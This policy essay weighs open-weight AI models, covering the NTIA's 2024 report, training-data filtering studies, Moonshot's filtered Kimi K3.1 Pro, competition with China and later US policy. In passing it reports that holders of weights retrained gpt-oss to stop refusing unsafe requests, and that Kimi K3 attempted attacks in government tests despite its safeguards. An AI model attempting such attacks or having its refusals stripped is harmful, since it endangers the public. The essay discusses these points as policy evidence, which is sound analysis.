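Chau accepts that experts may always find a way around a model's safeguards, but he thinks it is enough to stop lay users. He suggests that getting past many layers of safeguards might eventually take the equivalent of a PhD in "prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests to a model, just as making a biological weapon might take a PhD in biology.

That is a reasonable standard for a closed model. Each user has to get past the safeguards, and the company can fix a weakness when it learns of one. If one user in 10,000 has the necessary skill, the safeguards would fail against 100 users in a million.

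With an open model, any one of those 100 people could remove the safeguards and post the altered version online. The other 999,900 would only have to download it, without needing the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack that skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. NTIA noted that people can share altered models, along with instructions for misusing them, without the developer's knowledge.

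Wallace and colleagues showed that someone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. Their retrained gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the government tests despite its safeguards.

Chau's standard might hold if the model had never been trained on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that might bear on biological threats, about 8% of the main training collection in the strictest version. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still performed poorly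 on it. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

This makes it harder for the one skilled person who might share an altered model. That person would need a large collection of specialist text as well as a computer, and O'Brien and colleagues note that their dataset and its companion tests cost more than $200,000 to create. A rich or well-connected attacker could still manage it. The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied by a user, and none of the defenses in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

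The models were also much weaker than the leading open ones, and the researchers tested only their factual knowledge. OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biology data, and saw no substantial effect.

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a leading model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data but kept material on general programming. Moonshot reported that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

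The cuts removed 9.5 points from a gain of 57.2, or about a sixth. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Chau's point about dual-use technology has some force here, because finding a flaw takes much the same ability whether one means to repair or exploit it.

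Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test, so by that measure Moonshot's released model was behind what was already available. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the hacking risk and planned to release them about two weeks after the model's launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

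Neither company's caution contradicts Chau's opposition to regulation, since he can welcome precautions that developers choose for themselves. But both companies acted on the model before anyone had misused it, because they could not have taken it back afterward.

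## What did Chau's group ask of the NTIA, and what did the government do?

No copy of a submission from Alliance for the Future to the NTIA has been found, so it is unclear what the group asked for. The AI Alliance, a separate coalition, submitted a comment that wanted the government to base any regulation on independent research into marginal risk, according to *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of comments compiled by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software.

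Several companies in the selection took positions close to Chau's. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level". Marc Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, warned NTIA about AI companies that call for special treatment of open models to protect themselves from competition. The selection leans toward openness and leaves out CAIP, which asked for restrictions.

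### NTIA's three options

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set out three approaches.

The government could restrict weights by forbidding their publication, controlling exports, requiring licenses or making developers widen access in stages. Restrictions might keep a dangerous biological model away from terrorists or slow a rival country's military research. They would also hinder safety research and could drive talent abroad. If foreign developers kept publishing similar models, US restrictions would not remove the danger. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

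At the other extreme, the government could accept open weights or promote them, for instance with subsidies and purchasing rules. This would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would make it harder for officials to understand and prepare for new dangers.

The NTIA chose a middle course. The government would monitor models and build up its ability to respond. The agency didn't think the evidence justified either restrictions or a promise never to impose them. It also pointed out that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question.

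Monitoring would still involve some regulation. The NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures for both open and closed models and, "if appropriate", to compel them. It acknowledged that this could be expensive, especially for small companies.

### What could justify restrictions later

The NTIA wrote that officials should consider stepping in when the marginal risks of open weights "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. Besides making the usual comparison with closed models and existing tools, officials had to ask what a new model would add to the open models people could already download.

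For each danger, the government would choose indicators to watch, thresholds for concern and possible responses. NTIA illustrated this method with a grid for weapons, which it did not offer as a policy. One axis showed how much training a person would need to make a weapon with AI's help, and the other showed how hard the materials were to get. If an average person could make the weapon with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the suggested response was to restrict models. If it took a specialized doctorate and the supplier faced no legal restrictions, the suggested response was to restrict the materials. If it took a doctorate and the supplier was heavily regulated, officials would do nothing.

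The NTIA conceded that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after a developer had released the model. To address this, it proposed testing the best closed models, since open ones would probably acquire the same abilities later. It called the delay between the two the "policymaking runway".

Officials now have much less time to act before open models catch up with closed ones. In 2024 comments, CAIP put that lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months. NTIA's inquiry took nine months from Biden's order to the finished report. If officials took that long today after spotting a dangerous ability in a closed model, they would finish about five months after open models had caught up. The plan can work now only if officials agree on the thresholds and responses in advance.

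### Chau's verdict

Chau was delighted with most of the report. "We are so back," he wrote in From the New World. He believed that AI's benefits easily outweighed its costs, but even a balanced assessment pleased him because he thought regulators usually looked only for harm. He praised NTIA for listing concrete benefits beside risks that he considered purely hypothetical. Other advocates of open models also welcomed the recommendation, including the AI Alliance and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which responded in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*.

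Chau said the agency had picked the middle option "in classic agency report style", rejecting both "full throated advocacy" for open source and immediate restrictions. This slightly understates the report's support for open models, which NTIA suggested the government could subsidize. His essay doesn't mention the compulsory audits, the part of the plan that a group opposed to AI-specific regulation would be most likely to fight.

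A reader commented under the essay that it was a sensible precaution to leave current models alone while keeping the option to restrict later ones, and that the priority was to preserve that option. The reader thought many people who wanted to restrict current models were trying to set a precedent for more powerful ones, and that a clear roadmap for future restrictions would reduce some of the pressure to restrict models now.

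This is a good reply, and Chau could accept much of it. Clear thresholds would protect harmless models as well as catch dangerous ones. The option may make a company hesitate to spend $100 million on a model that the government might forbid it to publish, but vague rules would worry that company more than precise ones. A harder problem is that the government, according to NTIA, could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

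Chau's complaints about definitions are partly fair. Besides doubting the order's size threshold, he objected that NTIA used "foundation model" to mean the same as "dual-use foundation model", while admitting that the first term is broader. This usage is confusing, but NTIA stated it openly and it doesn't affect the recommendation. The agency shared his doubts about size, noting that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, too small to meet the order's definition, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

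Chau was more worried about bias. The NTIA had written that open weights make it much easier to test models for discrimination. Chau answered that American regulators often look for disparate impact, where a practice affects one group worse than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Anyone can find that from a model's results without seeing its weights. For example, the results might show that a hiring tool accepted 400 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 of 1,000 from another. Chau pointed out that the AI discrimination lawsuit the NTIA cited was about a closed résumé-screening tool.

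Chau is right about detecting a gap, but weights can help researchers find its cause and fix it. He also overstated his case when he said that NTIA cited nothing to support its claim. The agency's endnotes quote Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, on how openness can help people identify biases, and Google on a method for reducing gender bias in BERT, an older language model.

Chau's underlying fear was that a Democratic administration would treat unequal results as proof of discrimination and push developers to build more models like Gemini. The NTIA had only called for more research on whether open models worsen discrimination.

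### Competition with China

Chau was most encouraged by NTIA's attention to the geopolitical benefits of open weights. In *From the New World*, he argued that the United States could not expect a large, permanent research lead over China. He compared that hope to thinking sanctions could have kept the Soviet Union out of space. He argued that the United States should instead make sure the best AI on the world market was American, and he considered open weights critical to this.

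The NTIA explained how such influence might work. If people in another country can freely use a good American model, they have less reason to pay for their own. They build their products on American technology and train their engineers to use it, and the United States gains more say over international standards.

But NTIA warned that a hostile government could use the same weights for military planning without paying to train a model, which would undercut US limits on chip exports. CNAS wrote in a comment that Chinese laboratories had already borrowed the design and training process of Meta's Llama models.

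The first half of Chau's argument has held up well. By December 2026, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the closed American models that the public could use. But the Soviet comparison leaves out the value of a short lead, because controls can be worthwhile even if they only delay a rival.

In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. But by December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the leading closed models as the Chinese model was.

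China's success supports Chau's view that open models are a good way to win users abroad. It also shows that avoiding restrictions isn't enough to make American open models the best. The NTIA had advised against restrictions, but American companies still kept their strongest models closed. They had commercial reasons that deregulation doesn't remove.

The Chinese lead weakens the objection that American releases help the Chinese military. If China already has a better open model than Ergo, Amazon gives the Chinese military little by publishing Ergo's weights. The objection would be much stronger if Anthropic or OpenAI published its best model.

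It is harder to judge how much influence a country gains when foreigners use its models. In a 2025 submission to the White House, Chau's group called AI models "carriers of the culture in which they originate" and warned that Chinese ones could spread the Communist Party's views. But anyone can retrain an open model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. This limits American soft power as much as it limits Chinese propaganda, though most users will never retrain a model.

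### US policy in 2025 and 2026

When Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the directive behind NTIA's report, whose recommendations had never been binding. In February the new administration requested ideas for a national AI plan. Chau's group, Alliance for the Future, replied with its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), dated March 14. The response names no individual author, and Chau may have left by then, so it is safer to attribute its position to the group than to him.

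The group asked the government not to restrict the development, release or use of open models. It argued that many businesses need models they can run privately, adapt to local needs or use on isolated devices. It said those businesses would turn to Chinese developers if American ones didn't supply such models.

The group also wanted federal agencies such as DARPA, which funds research for the US military, to support the development of open models. This goes beyond leaving companies alone and responds to the weakness that China's success exposed. A grant could help pay for a model that no company could profitably give away. The group didn't say how much this would cost, and training a leading model is far more expensive than an ordinary research project.

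The rest of the submission was more typical of Alliance for the Future. The group wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and stay out of AI treaties. It opposed making developers liable for crimes that others commit with their models, arguing that the car industry might never have developed if manufacturers had been liable for drunk driving.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models, partly for their geopolitical value, and left developers to decide whether to release their models. That was close to what Chau had wanted from the NTIA a year earlier. His group can't claim much credit, because many larger organizations had argued for the same thing.

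The group then focused less on open weights. In October 2025, Alliance for the Future (2025) sent the White House six priorities, including a single national framework for AI and faster permits for data centers, but none was about open models. Chau had left by then, and the administration was already on the group's side.

Part of NTIA's approach continued after the change of administration. The agency had wanted federal experts to test leading models, and in July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Such tests give officials some of the evidence NTIA wanted them to collect, but don't commit them to any response.

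In 2026 the debate reportedly turned to proposals to limit Chinese open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that the United States should lead in open-weight AI. It accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against them instead of sweeping restrictions on useful techniques. Such restrictions could affect distillation, which Chau considered one of the main ways for trailing companies to catch up. Nvidia has a stake in the outcome because it sells chips for running open models.

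A ban on Chinese models could work fairly well for American government agencies and large companies, which have lawyers and auditors, but it would do little to stop a criminal with a downloaded copy. Law-abiding American users who want open weights would have to use weaker models until domestic developers caught up. The ban would also do nothing to make American models more attractive abroad.

The US government has more power over American developers than over foreign ones. An order like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June might stop Amazon from publishing its next model, but it would not bind Moonshot in China.
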